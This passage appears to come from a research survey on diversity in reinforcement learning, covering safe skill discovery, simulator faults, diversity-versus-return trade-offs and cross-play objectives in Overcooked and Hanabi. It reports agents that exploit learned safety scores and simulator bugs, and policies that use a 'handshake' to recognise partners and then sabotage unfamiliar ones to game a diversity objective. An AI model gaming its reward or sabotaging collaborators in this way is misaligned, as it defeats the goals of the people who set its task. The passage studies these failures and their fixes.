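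On the image-based cheetah, FoG flipped least often among the methods that learned to move, while covering about as much ground as METRA. DoDont flipped in more than 35% of episodes. Yang and colleagues found that its classifier had relied partly on floor colour and gave high scores to bad postures it had not seen before. These results come from their own rerun of a competing method, with three training runs, but they show a general weakness of learned scores, which give the optimiser something new to exploit.

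The scores from foundation models are also unreliable. An agent trained on them alone learned only static postures. When Yang and colleagues randomly reversed some of the scores during training, the cheetah flipped more often but covered nearly as much ground as before. A user who looked only at coverage would therefore not notice that the scores had stopped working. Setting the multiplier to zero for unwanted states can also restrict exploration too much in some tasks.

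Multiplication reduces the reward for an unwanted step to zero but not below. A METRA skill that spends 10 of its 200 steps in a hazardous area loses at most 10 of a possible 200 in reward. Crossing the hazard can therefore still increase the total reward if there is a large safe area on the other side.

### Human preferences

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, ask for human judgements during training instead. A person sees two short stretches of behaviour and chooses the better one. The method, HaSD, learns a reward r̂ that makes these choices likely:

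$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

where σ¹ and σ² are the two stretches. The agent then receives the LSD reward plus α times r̂. Because the feedback continues while the skills develop, people can object to behaviour that nobody foresaw. This matters for simulator faults, which are hard to film in advance.

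An added preference reward, unlike a multiplier, can make the total reward for a hazardous step negative, but a large enough diversity reward can still make it positive. If entering a hazard lowers the preference reward by 1 and raises the diversity reward by 2, the net change is positive when the preference weight α is 1 and negative when it is 3. Kim and colleagues tested adding their classifier's output to the reward instead of multiplying by it, and none of the additive versions avoided a hazardous area as well as the multiplicative one. They acknowledge that careful tuning might close the gap. Hussonnois and colleagues make tuning easier in one version of their method by giving the policy α as an extra input, so that a user can choose the balance after training without supplying more feedback.

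In a simulated room with hazards, HaSD's skills avoided the dangerous areas and still covered the safe ones well. Methods that first maximised the safety reward and then added diversity also avoided the hazards but covered less. In most of these experiments a program replaced the human judge, usually with no limit on the number of questions, so the results show what the method can do with plentiful and consistent feedback. HaSD also trains on the diversity reward alone at first, because early behaviour gives a judge little to compare, and nothing keeps the agent out of danger during that phase.

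### Safety constraints on a real robot

A fall in simulation costs nothing, but on hardware it can end the experiment. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, trained a real four-legged robot with a method called URSA and made safety a constraint:

$$\max\;V(s,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert(1-\gamma)\psi(s,z)-z\rVert\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad C(s,z)\le0$$

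V is the expected return, with rewards for stable forward movement. The first constraint keeps the robot's average features ψ, scaled by 1 − γ, close to those that the code z specifies. C is the expected sum of future safety costs. People define the safe states by hand, here by requiring an upright posture, and the cost is positive only outside them. URSA also stores features only from safe states and samples new skills near the stored features, so a fall does not become a skill to practise.

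The constraint applies to a sum of costs, so it is weaker than a ban on unsafe states. If each safe step has a cost of −1 and a fall has a cost of 5, ten safe steps can offset one fall. Setting the cost of every safe state to zero would prevent this.

After five hours of data collection on the real robot, URSA had learned a repertoire of skills that was useful when parts of the robot failed. It beat the comparison methods in three of five real damage scenarios, with two runs each, and in five of nine simulated ones. In simulation, its skills covered about four times as many combinations of average joint angles as those of the other methods. When whole legs failed, a method with a near-optimality constraint did better than URSA. These figures don't measure how often the robot fell while learning the skills.

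Training on hardware does not entirely rule out simulator faults. URSA improves its policy inside a learned model of the robot, and the Doom agent exploited a model of this kind. The difference is that URSA keeps trying its policy on the real robot and uses the new data to correct the model, so a skill that works only in the model should not last long.

### Searching for faults on purpose

Diversity search's tendency to reach unusual situations is useful for finding faults. Fuchs and colleagues rely on it to find weaknesses in their hockey goalkeeper. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) keep a trained policy fixed and vary the starting situation to find different ways in which the policy fails.

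The researchers compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with random testing and with MDPFuzz, a testing tool that favours unfamiliar sequences of states. They gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated the experiment ten times. MAP-Elites searched for situations in which the policy earned as little reward as possible, while novelty search used only the policy's behaviour to guide its search. The table shows the number of failures found relative to random testing.

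| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

Novelty search was unreliable. On the lander, its results varied a good deal between repetitions. On the walker, its advantage depended on how the researchers described behaviour. One choice of two features gave about 90% more failures than random testing, while another gave about 20% fewer. MAP-Elites always did better than random testing, probably because it also takes into account how badly the policy performs.

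Many types of failing behaviour can share one cause. On the lander, MAP-Elites found 189% more types than random testing, with types defined by position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground. Yet the final states of the failed landings were up to 30% closer together than in random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the lander touched down in many places and then hit the same edge of the landscape. Fixing that one problem might therefore remove many of the supposedly different faults.

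### When a fault is worth finding

Whether a policy that relies on a fault is useful depends first on where it will run. The Q*bert bug is part of the game, so the exploit works for anyone who wants points. The aircraft controller would be dangerous on a real ship because it applies an enormous force that only the simulator records as zero. Retesting in a second simulator can help distinguish such cases.

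The same controller can be useful to the people who maintain the simulator. Lehman and colleagues report that the braking experiment led to early work on using evolutionary search to test software. Controllers with low return are still useful for this purpose, and a near-optimality constraint could hide faults that ruin the task. Developers need a run they can repeat and, ideally, one example of each underlying error. If one correction to the collision code stops a hundred throws of different lengths, those throws count as a single discovery.

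Gaits that merely surprise their designers need a different test, which is whether they are practical for their intended use. Walking on the elbows may be a good option for a robot with broken feet, provided that its real elbows can bear the load. Sliding on the hips may be acceptable for a simulated character but not for an expensive humanoid robot. A policy that fails this test might still count as an alternative hypothesis about what a model could have learned.

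## Loss of return, copies and sacrificed members

Diversity pressure can fail even when the simulator is sound and the measure captures a difference people care about. The cause is then how the method combines diversity with return, or how it reduces the differences between many policies to one score. Some policies may stop performing the task while others become copies of each other, and an average over the set can still look good.

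### How a bonus makes failure optimal

Suppose that a robot walks 10 m in every episode, in any direction it likes, and its return is the number of metres it gets to the east. An earlier policy heads due east and earns 10. A new policy that turns by an angle θ earns 10 cos θ and ends 20 sin(θ/2) metres away from the earlier one. With that distance as a bonus of weight λ, the new policy maximises

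$$10\cos\theta+20\,\lambda\sin(\theta/2)$$

For weights up to 2, the maximum is where sin(θ/2) = λ/2.

| Weight λ | Best heading | Return | Distance from the earlier policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.5° off east | 9.8 | 2 m |
| 1 | 60° off east | 5 | 10 m |
| 2 | due west | −10 | 20 m |

At a weight of 1, the robot loses half its return, and at a weight of 2 it walks the wrong way. Better training would not help, since these are the true optima. A user also cannot reuse a safe weight from another task, because its effect depends on the units. If the bonus were measured in kilometres, a weight of 1 would hardly turn the robot.

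Squaring the distance, as DOMiNO does, makes a fixed weight even harder to choose. The objective becomes 10 + (400λ − 20) sin²(θ/2), which is highest due east if λ is below 0.05 and due west if it is above. The new policy is either an exact copy or a complete failure, and no weight singles out a heading in between. Zahavy and colleagues saw a similar jump when they varied the fixed weight while training ten policies to make a simulated two-legged walker stand. The set went abruptly from high diversity with no quality to high quality with no diversity.

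### Multiplying reward by diversity

Multiplication looks safer, because a worthless action then earns no bonus of its own. But such an action still makes the rewarded actions around it more distinctive. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* shows that this can rank a poor policy above a nearly optimal one. In the paper's example, actions A and B earn 1 and action C earns 0. The agent draws several actions, and the objective multiplies each action's reward by the share of the other draws that differ from it. With p as the probability of an action, the expected score is

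$$p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)$$

A policy that chooses A 99% of the time and C 1% of the time earns 0.99 on average but scores only 0.0099. One that chooses A and C equally often earns 0.5 and scores 0.25, about 25 times as much. The overall optimum is still sound, since choosing A and B equally often earns 1 and scores 0.5. Earlier in training, however, an agent that has found A but not B can raise its score by choosing the worthless C more often.

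The same thing happens when a problem has one correct answer. If k of n sampled answers are correct, the score for the sample is k(n − k)/(n − 1). With eight answers, the score is 2.3 when four are correct, 1 when seven are and 0 when all are.

Some methods multiply the average reward of the whole sample by its diversity, and this can change which policy is optimal. With four draws and the average pairwise difference as the measure of diversity, the best policy chooses C about 9% of the time and earns 0.91. A diversity bonus added to the reward has this effect only when its weight is large. In the same example, the best policy never chooses C at weights up to 1, but at a weight of 2 it chooses C one time in six.

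The paper's own method, ROSA, uses a separate reward function for each acceptable answer instead of a diversity bonus. Here, one function rewards only A and the other rewards only B. The agent draws several actions, and only the best one counts under each reward function. With two draws, an equal mix of A and B scores 0.75, always choosing A scores 0.5, and an equal mix of A and C scores 0.375. Adding C never helps, because neither function rewards it.

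The experiments concern a single policy sampled several times, so they are only indirect evidence about sets of separate policies. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on mathematics problems, using four reward functions that each rewarded correct answers in a different range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, whereas ROSA's answers covered all four ranges with no loss of accuracy. In another test, two reward functions rewarded opposite outputs. The policy learned nothing under ordinary training because the two rewards cancelled out, and a multiplicative diversity bonus did not help, but with ROSA it learned to produce both kinds of output. ROSA requires someone to specify the acceptable alternatives in advance, so it cannot be used to search for unknown ones.

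### The cost in return on a humanoid

Fu and colleagues measured return and diversity for sets of four policies that control a walking humanoid, averaged over five runs. They measured diversity as the distance between joint torques, which jitter can inflate. The comparison includes SMERL, a 2020 method that adds a diversity bonus only while the return is high enough.

| Method | Average return | Share of ordinary return | Diversity |
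|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (PPO) | 5299 | 100% | – |
| DIPG, the method of Masood and Doshi-Velez | 5191 | 98% | 0.12 |
| DvD, the determinant method of Parker-Holder and colleagues | 4498 | 85% | 0.40 |
| SMERL | 4253 | 80% | 0.01 |
| SIPO-WD, Fu and colleagues' learned distance | 3763 | 71% | 0.71 |
| SIPO-RBF, Fu and colleagues' kernel | 3508 | 66% | 0.53 |
| RSPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues | 1455 | 27% | 0.53 |

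SMERL achieved a fifth less return than ordinary training and practically no diversity. The kernel version achieved more than twice the return of RSPO at the same diversity score, so reporting only the diversity score would make the two methods look equal.

Returns also declined within the sets, which the averages don't show. The kernel version's four policies earned 4864, 3747, 3092 and 2333 in order of training, a decline of 52%. Each new policy has to differ from one more predecessor and has no minimum return to meet. With the learned distance, the decline was only 8%, from 3909 to 3590.

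Diversity accounts for only part of the missing return, however. The first policy in a sequence has no earlier policies to differ from, so it trains on the task alone. With the learned distance, this first policy's return was 1,390 below PPO's, which accounts for most of the gap of 1,536 in the table. Compared with the first policy in the same sequence, return fell by about 4% on average with the learned distance and about 28% with the kernel. These percentages are rough because results varied widely between runs.

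On other tasks, diversity did not always lower win rates. All methods won every game on the easy StarCraft map. In the football counter-attack, ordinary training won 50% of games, the kernel version 70% and RSPO 76%. Ordinary training may get stuck on a mediocre strategy there, and avoiding earlier solutions can then lead to a better one. However, the learned distance won only 41%, and each figure comes from only three runs.

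### Copies and outliers in a set

Besides accounting for return, a method has to combine the distances between policies in the set. Suppose each policy's behaviour is a position on a line from 0 to 1. The table compares three sets of four policies under four scores. The determinant score uses a kernel of width 1/3.

| Positions | Mean distance between pairs | Smallest distance | Mean squared distance to nearest | Determinant |
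|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

In a set of four policies, the mean distance between pairs is highest when the set is made up of two policies and a copy of each, because four of the six pairs are then as far apart as possible. A user who asked for four options would get only two different ones.

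A single distant policy can also account for all of a set's mean distance. Suppose nine of ten policies are identical and successful, while the tenth abandons the task and ends up 10 units away. Nine of the 45 pairs are then 10 units apart, so the mean distance is 2. Ten successful policies confined to a line of length 1 can reach a mean of at most 0.56. If each successful policy earns a return of 1 and the outlier earns nothing, the average return is still 0.9. The method can therefore score well on both measures by sacrificing one member, with no pressure on the other nine to differ.

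In football, average win rates hid failures of this sort. On the corner task, the policies that Fu and colleagues trained with SMERL won 67% of games on average, but some never won a game, so the researchers could not calculate one of their diversity scores for the method.

Measuring each policy's distance to its nearest neighbour is meant to detect copies. *DGPO* uses this measure because mutual information, as DIAYN uses it, reflects only how far each policy is from the average of the whole set. But averaging the nearest distances can again reward outliers. If the distances are squared, as in DOMiNO, one long distance counts for more than several medium ones, so three copies and an outlier score 0.25, more than twice as much as four evenly spaced policies.

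This flaw matters more when the score is used to compare the diversity of finished sets than when it is used in training. During training, DOMiNO rewards each policy for moving away from its nearest neighbour and ignores the effect on the others' distances, so three near-copies still push each other apart. Taking the logarithm of each distance instead of its square would remove the problem, because a single exact copy would then lower the score to minus infinity.

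The smallest distance in the set also reveals any copy, because it falls to zero, but it ignores all pairs except the closest. Positions 0, 0.1, 5 and 10 get the same score as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The determinant of a kernel matrix takes all pairs into account. With a kernel of width 1, it is about 0.01 for the first of these sets and about 10⁻¹¹ for the second. A pair of copies reduces the determinant to zero, however far away the other policies are. However, the result depends heavily on the kernel width, and the score approaches its maximum of 1 once all policies are far apart compared with that width. Fu and colleagues could not train the determinant method with ten football policies, or on the football tasks with full teams, because it needed more than 24 GB of graphics memory.

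A single policy can satisfy some objectives that seem to need a set. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* analyses methods that look for a set of policies robust to the worst possible reward. An opponent chooses weights for the features of behaviour, and the set's score is that of its best member under those weights. The paper proves that the policy with the smallest average features is an optimal set by itself. If the features are the speeds of a robot's legs, a robot that stands still earns 0 under every choice of weights. No set can guarantee more, because the opponent can set all the weights to zero. Filling the rest of the set with copies of the motionless policy would not lower the score.

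### SMERL and DGPO

SMERL protects the return with a threshold. Its reward at each step is

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+c\;\mathbf 1[J(\pi)\ge\alpha v^*]\;r_{\text{div}}$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 while the policy earns at least the fraction α of the best return, and 0 otherwise. If the search for diversity lowers a policy's return below this threshold, the bonus drops to zero and the policy trains on the task alone until its return recovers.

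The weight c still has to be right. A threshold of 9 allows the walking robot to turn by up to 26°. If its bonus is the squared distance and c is below 0.05, it heads due east anyway, because turning loses more return than the weighted bonus adds. If c is above 0.05, it turns until it reaches the threshold and then hovers there. Zahavy and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they combined the SMERL rule with their own diversity measure. The weight that worked best for ten policies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes. This sensitivity may also help explain SMERL's score of 0.01 on the humanoid. Another possible reason is that tiny differences can satisfy the original method's classifier reward.

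*DGPO* uses one threshold for diversity and another for return. It trains a single network with a code z for each strategy, and the reward depends on which thresholds the strategies currently meet.

| | Return below target | Return at or above target |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity below threshold | diversity reward only | diversity reward, counted twice |
| Diversity at or above threshold | task reward only | task reward plus diversity reward |

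The diversity reward comes from a classifier q that guesses the code:

$$r_{\text{div}}=\min_{z'\ne z}\log\frac{q(z\mid s)}{q(z\mid s)+q(z'\mid s)}$$

The log-probability that the classifier assigns to a strategy's correct code is 0 when the classifier is certain and −0.69 when another code is equally likely. It cannot rise above 0, so an outlier cannot score higher to offset copies. Three copies and one distinct strategy average −0.82, so requiring an average of at least −0.1 would exclude that set. A set of twenty with one pair of copies and eighteen distinct strategies averages −0.07 and would pass.

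The return target has a similar weakness, since DGPO applies it to the average over all codes. Ten strategies meet a target of 0.9 exactly if nine earn 1 and one earns nothing. The table also shows that the task reward has no influence while diversity is too low, so strategies can learn to differ before they learn to do the task.

The paper acknowledges that one cannot strictly solve both constrained problems at once and calls the combined reward an approximation. In two small multi-agent tasks with several optimal solutions, only DGPO and RSPO found all of them. DGPO was more than 1.7 times as fast as RSPO in the easier task and 15 times as fast in the harder one.

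### DOMiNO's floor for every policy

DOMiNO applies the near-optimality constraint to each policy separately, so a successful majority cannot hide a sacrificed member. One policy trains only on the task, and its return serves as the estimate of v\*. Every other policy i receives the reward

$$r_{\text{div}}+\mu_i\,r_{\text{task}}$$

The multiplier μᵢ rises while the policy's return is below αv\* and falls while it is above, so there is no need to find a fixed weight. For the walking robot with α = 0.9, the constraint permits any heading within 26° of east, and the most distant of these ends 4.5 m from the earlier policy's endpoint. Squaring the distance no longer causes a jump.

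Zahavy and colleagues found that returns in the standing task depended on α but hardly on the number of policies. Lower values of α allowed more diversity. With ten policies at α = 0.9, the walker stood on both legs, on either leg, with one leg lifted forwards or backwards, or with its legs spread.

These differences helped when the researchers altered the robot or its surroundings. They tried each of the ten policies for ten episodes, picked the best and tested it for another forty. With small changes, the chosen policy did about as well as a single policy from ordinary training. With larger changes, its return was 1.5 to 2 times as high.

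DOMiNO can also stop rewarding distance once the policies are far enough apart. If ℓ is the distance between a policy's average features ψᵢ and those of its nearest neighbour, ψⱼ, the diversity reward becomes

$$r_{\text{div}}=\big(1-(\ell/\ell_0)^3\big)\;\phi(s,a)\cdot(\psi_i-\psi_j)$$

At half the target distance ℓ₀, the factor in front is 0.875, so the policies still repel each other almost at full strength. The factor is zero at ℓ₀ and negative beyond it, so an extreme outlier loses reward and is pulled back towards the other policies. In the experiments, users could set the quality of a set and the distance between its policies almost independently through α and ℓ₀.

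### What a policy can do with a tenth of its return

The floor limits how much return a policy may lose but not how the policy loses it. For example, a robot might earn 1 for every step it spends working at a machine, up to 1,000 in an episode. With α = 0.9, it can spend 100 steps elsewhere. Two policies could spend those steps standing in opposite corners of the hall, each 10 m from the machine. Ignoring the walk there, this moves each policy's average position by 1 m, so the averages are 2 m apart and the squared distance is 4. Two policies that work the whole time, but on opposite sides of the machine, may have average positions only 1 m apart, for a squared distance of 1. Idling in opposite corners would then score four times as much as a real difference in how the robot works.

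A stricter floor reduces this problem. At α = 0.99, a policy can idle for only ten steps, and the squared distance that idling can produce falls to 0.04. But the stricter floor also excludes any real alternative that loses 2% of the return.

With a target distance of 1 m, policies that already work on opposite sides would gain nothing by idling. Two policies on the same side could still reach the target by idling in opposite corners for 50 steps each. Once they have learned to do this, shortening the idle time brings them closer than 1 m, and the diversity reward pushes them apart again.

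The floor also depends on the reward's zero point. Suppose a walking robot can earn 100 for its progress and 1,000 for staying upright. The best return is 1,100, so the floor at α = 0.9 is 990. A robot that stands still earns 1,000 and passes. If all returns are negative, a fraction of the best return doesn't work as a floor. When the best return is −10, for example, the floor is −9, which no policy can reach.

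Fu and colleagues object to hard floors on return because strategies worth finding can earn very different returns. Their method "fully accepts sub-optimal strategies". The four strategies they show for the football corner task won 78%, 57%, 56% and 31% of games. A floor at 90% of the best win rate would be 70%, which would leave only one strategy. Whether that is a loss depends on the purpose. Someone who studies tactics may want to see a move that wins 57% of the time, while a clinician has little use for a treatment that works much less often than the best one. The win rates had standard deviations of 16 to 38 percentage points, so a strict floor might also have removed some strategies by chance.

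### All policies press the same way

A floor on return can also hold every policy at the first solution that works. Braun and colleagues used DOMiNO to train five policies that made a robot arm press a button in a box. The diversity measure compared joint angles and the contact forces between the button and each part of the robot, so pressing with a different part would have directly raised the score. Yet all five policies in a training run often pressed with the same part, which varied from run to run. Training could therefore find several solutions, and taking one policy from each run might have given more variety than taking all five from a single run.

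Braun and colleagues attribute this to the drop in return between two solutions. A policy that presses with its hand must stop doing so before it can learn to press with its forearm. In the meantime, its return falls below the floor, so the weight on the task reward rises and the policy goes back to pressing with its hand. In their version, the weights are σ(λ) for the task and 1 − σ(λ) for diversity, where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, both weights are 0.5. If a long spell below the floor raises λ to 3, the diversity weight falls to 0.05.

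Similarly, in a maze where the robot had to move a rod past six obstacles, most of DOMiNO's ten policies took the safe way around the whole group. Reaching the routes between the obstacles meant incurring collision penalties.

When Braun and colleagues sharply raised the collision penalties in the button task, DOMiNO's policies stopped touching the button and their returns fell to nearly zero. A relative floor does not prevent this, because if the best policy so far earns almost nothing, 90% of its return is also almost nothing, and a robot that stays away from the button meets the requirement.

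Adding noise to the network's weights to increase random exploration helped in the maze, but in the button task it caused so many collisions that the final policies tended to avoid contact.

### Searching over whole movements first

To fix this, Braun and colleagues look for different solutions before training any policy. In the first stage, a smooth curve with a few control points describes each movement from start to finish. An evolutionary algorithm shifts the control points, runs the resulting movements and looks for a diverse set that satisfies the near-optimality constraint. Shifting one control point changes a long stretch of the movement, so the search can jump from a press with the hand to a press with the forearm without going through half-learned policies. This stage adds up the logarithms of the distances, which penalizes copies heavily.

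The movements are fixed sequences of commands and cannot react to disturbances, so in the second stage DOMiNO trains policies that respond to the current state. Half of each training batch comes from the best quarter of the stored movements and half from new experience. Policies trained on the stored movements without a diversity reward collapsed to similar behaviour. Policies that first imitated the movements and then trained with ordinary DOMiNO had lower return and less diversity than policies that kept using the stored data.

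Across the maze, cube-pushing, cube-flipping and button tasks, this method reached 1.5 times the diversity of the strongest alternative at a similar return. All methods used the same total number of simulation steps, and each result combines five runs. The return fell here too with the heavy collision penalties, but every policy still pressed the button.

The gain of 1.5 is in the average squared distance to the nearest policy. If all distances grew equally, the policies would be about 22% further apart, but a few outliers could produce the same figure. The button result is easier to interpret because the stored movements gave the policies different initial ways of making contact.

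The estimate of v\* also matters. Braun and colleagues use the highest return that any policy has reached so far, so the floor never drops when a policy temporarily performs worse. This raised the returns of both their method and plain DOMiNO. Its effect on diversity is less clear, since the paper reports a gain in one place and no change in another. Starting with the best return from the first stage made the results worse, because a floor that is high from the outset, rather than rising with performance, leaves the policies little freedom to differ while they are still learning.

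The approach still requires a person to choose which features should differ, and Braun and colleagues tested it only on short simulated tasks. It also needs tasks in which a fixed sequence of commands can earn a high return. Pressing a button is such a task, but a humanoid that cannot react will usually fall, so the first stage might find few gaits worth passing on.

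## Sabotage mistaken for incompatible conventions

In cooperative games, the task reward can measure diversity, so nobody has to choose which features should differ. Players need a convention, an arbitrary but shared solution to a recurring problem, such as who fetches the onions in a kitchen. If two pairs of players each do well but do badly after swapping partners, they probably follow different conventions. If the swap doesn't change their scores, whatever distinguishes the pairs has little effect on the task.

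In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh illustrate this with the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions into pots, plate the soup and deliver it. Two pairs can divide the work the same way but walk different routes. A measure based on cross-play does not count this as a difference, because mixed pairs deliver as much soup as the original pairs.

Cross-play can also reveal conventions that action-based bonuses miss. Sarkar and colleagues designed a small game in which two players each choose left or right three times without seeing each other's moves. Many combinations earn a reward S, and exactly one earns a reward G. When they trained two policies with a bonus for acting differently, both almost always settled on S. When they penalised cross-play reward instead, the second policy consistently found G.

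Methods of this kind train each new policy πₙ to maximise its self-play return minus a weighted cross-play return:

$$\max_{\pi_n}\; J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\lambda\,\max_{k<n} J(\pi_n,\pi_k)$$

Here J(π,π′) is the return when one player follows π and the other follows π′. The second term uses the earlier policy that works best with the new one. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) describes LIPO, which has the same objective but trains all policies at once.

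Sarkar and colleagues justify the objective by its benefit to future partners. Pair every possible partner with the policy in the set that suits it best, and average the returns. Adding πₙ to the set raises this average by at least

$$p(\pi_n)\,\Big[J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\max_{k<n} J(\pi_n,\pi_k)\Big]$$

where p(πₙ) is the probability that a future partner plays like πₙ. The training objective leaves out p. A policy can therefore score well through a large gap between self-play and cross-play, even if no real partner would ever play like it.

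Cross-play scores can mislead even when every policy plays sensibly. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) describes a task in which policies can head for any of four corner cells. Under LIPO's objective, a set of policies that covers all four corners scores 36 − 48α, where α is the weight on cross-play. A set that covers only two corners, each twice, scores 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α.

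### How a handshake raises the score

Self-play return does not depend on what a policy does in states that it never reaches with its own partner. Cross-play reaches such states, where only the negative term of the objective applies. Training can therefore make the policy play badly there without lowering its self-play return, provided that the policy has some information that identifies its partner.

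Sarkar and colleagues call such a recognition signal a handshake. In their Overcooked example, a cook first puts a plate in an odd place. In self-play, the partner follows the same policy and picks up the plate, and the two make soup. A partner from another training run keeps fetching onions, so the plate stays where it is. The cook then sabotages the game, for example by doing nothing for the rest of the episode. The sabotage can begin as early as the second time step.

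Suppose that an earlier pair delivers 10 soups and that λ is 0.5. The table compares three policies that training could add.

| New policy | Self-play | Cross-play | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same division of work, different routes | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| New division of work | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Same division of work, with a handshake and sabotage | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 |

The handshake reduces the saboteur's self-play return by only 0.2 soups, leaving 98% of it, so a near-optimality constraint on self-play would not exclude the saboteur. The saboteur also achieves lower cross-play than a really new convention would, because agents with different conventions often still earn some return together. Counting alternatives by low cross-play would therefore count the same strategy twice.

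### Mixed-play

CoMeDi, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, removes the advantage of sabotage by making partners harder to identify. It adds episodes of mixed-play to training. Up to a random time step, each player's actions come at random from either the new policy or an earlier one. Both players then follow the new policy until the end, and only this last part counts, with its normal positive reward. With J_M as the mixed-play return and πₖ as the most compatible earlier policy, the new policy maximises

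$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha\,J(\pi_n,\pi_k)+\beta\,J_M(\pi_n,\pi_k)$$

Suppose a cook sees the plate still where the cook left it, and cooperating from then on would bring five more soups with either partner. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the settings for Overcooked, sabotage raises the objective by 2.5 in a cross-play episode and lowers it by 5 in a mixed-play episode. If the two kinds of episode lead to this state about equally often, sabotage lowers the objective on average.

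Sarkar and colleagues tested different values of β in a game on a line of five positions. Two players move at the same time, by one or two positions each, and earn a point when they land on the same position. The game ends after two moves, so a perfect score is 2. A player who steps off the line ends the game early with a penalty, which makes sabotage easy to count. The table shows how the second policy played, alone and with the first.

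| Mixed-play weight β | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

The policy trained without mixed-play has the largest gap between self-play and cross-play scores, about 2.0, although it scores the lowest of the four in self-play. The policy trained at β = 0.5 has a smaller gap, 1.8, but is more useful. With a hand-written partner that prefers to move left, it scored 1.384, while the policy trained without mixed-play scored 0.384. Too much mixed-play can make policies too similar. At β = 1, the second policy copied the first in 24% of games.

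A study with 25 people suggests that mixed-play also produces better partners for humans. Sarkar and colleagues trained sets of eight Overcooked policies with and without mixed-play, then trained one agent on each set to cope with all its conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen where the cooks easily get in each other's way, people scored 3.68 on average with the mixed-play agent, 2.48 with the agent trained without it and 2.08 with an agent from plain self-play. In a smaller kitchen called Cramped Room, the scores were 4.72, 4.28 and 3.68. The agent trained without mixed-play was still a better partner than the self-play agent in both kitchens. In simulated games with two unfamiliar partners in five kitchens, the mixed-play agent beat the agent trained without it in eight of ten combinations.

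Mixed-play works only if a new handshake reduces the players' reward. If players can signal without losing reward, they can repeat the signal at every step. A policy can then play badly while the signal is missing and cooperate as soon as it returns, so it loses almost no reward in the switch to self-play. Sarkar and colleagues suggest removing such signals from the environment or penalizing their use.

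### Reinterpreting the past in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other hints and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for up to 25 points. Three wrong cards end the game with a score of zero, so a saboteur can ruin the game just by playing cards it knows are unplayable.

In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui and colleagues use the hidden cards to conceal the partner's identity during training. Their method, ADVERSITY, takes the moves and cards that the new policy has seen so far and chooses a partner at random for the next step. If it chooses the earlier policy, it draws a hidden hand that would be plausible had that policy made all the previous moves, lets that policy respond, and reverses the sign of the reward. Otherwise it draws the hand from a model of a less advanced version of the new policy, lets the new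 policy respond, and leaves the reward unchanged. The same visible history can lead to either reward, so the new policy cannot tell from it when sabotage would be rewarded.

Cui and colleagues compared ADVERSITY with a baseline that plays a quarter of its games with the earlier policy, under reversed rewards, and the rest with itself. They used each method to train three new policies to differ from each of four existing ones: Rank Bot, which prefers hints about rank; Color Bot, which prefers hints about colour; Clone Bot, which imitates human games; and OBL, which avoids arbitrary signals. All the new policies scored about 24 in self-play. The table shows the results when they were paired with the policies they were trained to differ from.

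| Existing policy | Cross-play, baseline | Cross-play, ADVERSITY | Known unplayable cards per game, baseline | Known unplayable cards per game, ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.00 | 1.94 | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 0.01 | 2.98 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 0.00 | 7.48 | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| OBL | 0.00 | 9.07 | 2.04 | 0.09 |

Judged by cross-play scores alone, the baseline would look more diverse in every row, but the card counts show why its scores are so low. ADVERSITY's counts are close to 0.057, the number of such cards OBL plays in self-play by mistake or as a gamble. The baseline's lower count with Color Bot is probably misleading, because a colour hint rarely proves a card unplayable, and the policy played cards blindly instead.

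Results with other partners support this reading. One ADVERSITY policy trained against Rank Bot scored only 2.21 with Rank Bot but 19.84 with Color Bot and 20.57 with OBL, so it was incompatible with one convention but worked well with others. The corresponding baseline policy scored at most 1.09 with any of the four partners.

ADVERSITY needs hidden information. In Overcooked both cooks see the whole kitchen, so a plate that nobody picked up may be impossible to explain as a result of self-play. The method also takes a lot of computation. Cui and colleagues trained seven successive versions of each policy, together with models of the hidden cards, and they name this computation as the main obstacle to producing large sets of policies.

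### Rational policy gradient

Hiding the partner's identity cannot prevent sabotage if a policy can sabotage without recognizing its partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) shows this with a one-move game in which one player chooses A or B, the other chooses C, D or E, and both receive the same reward.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
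| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

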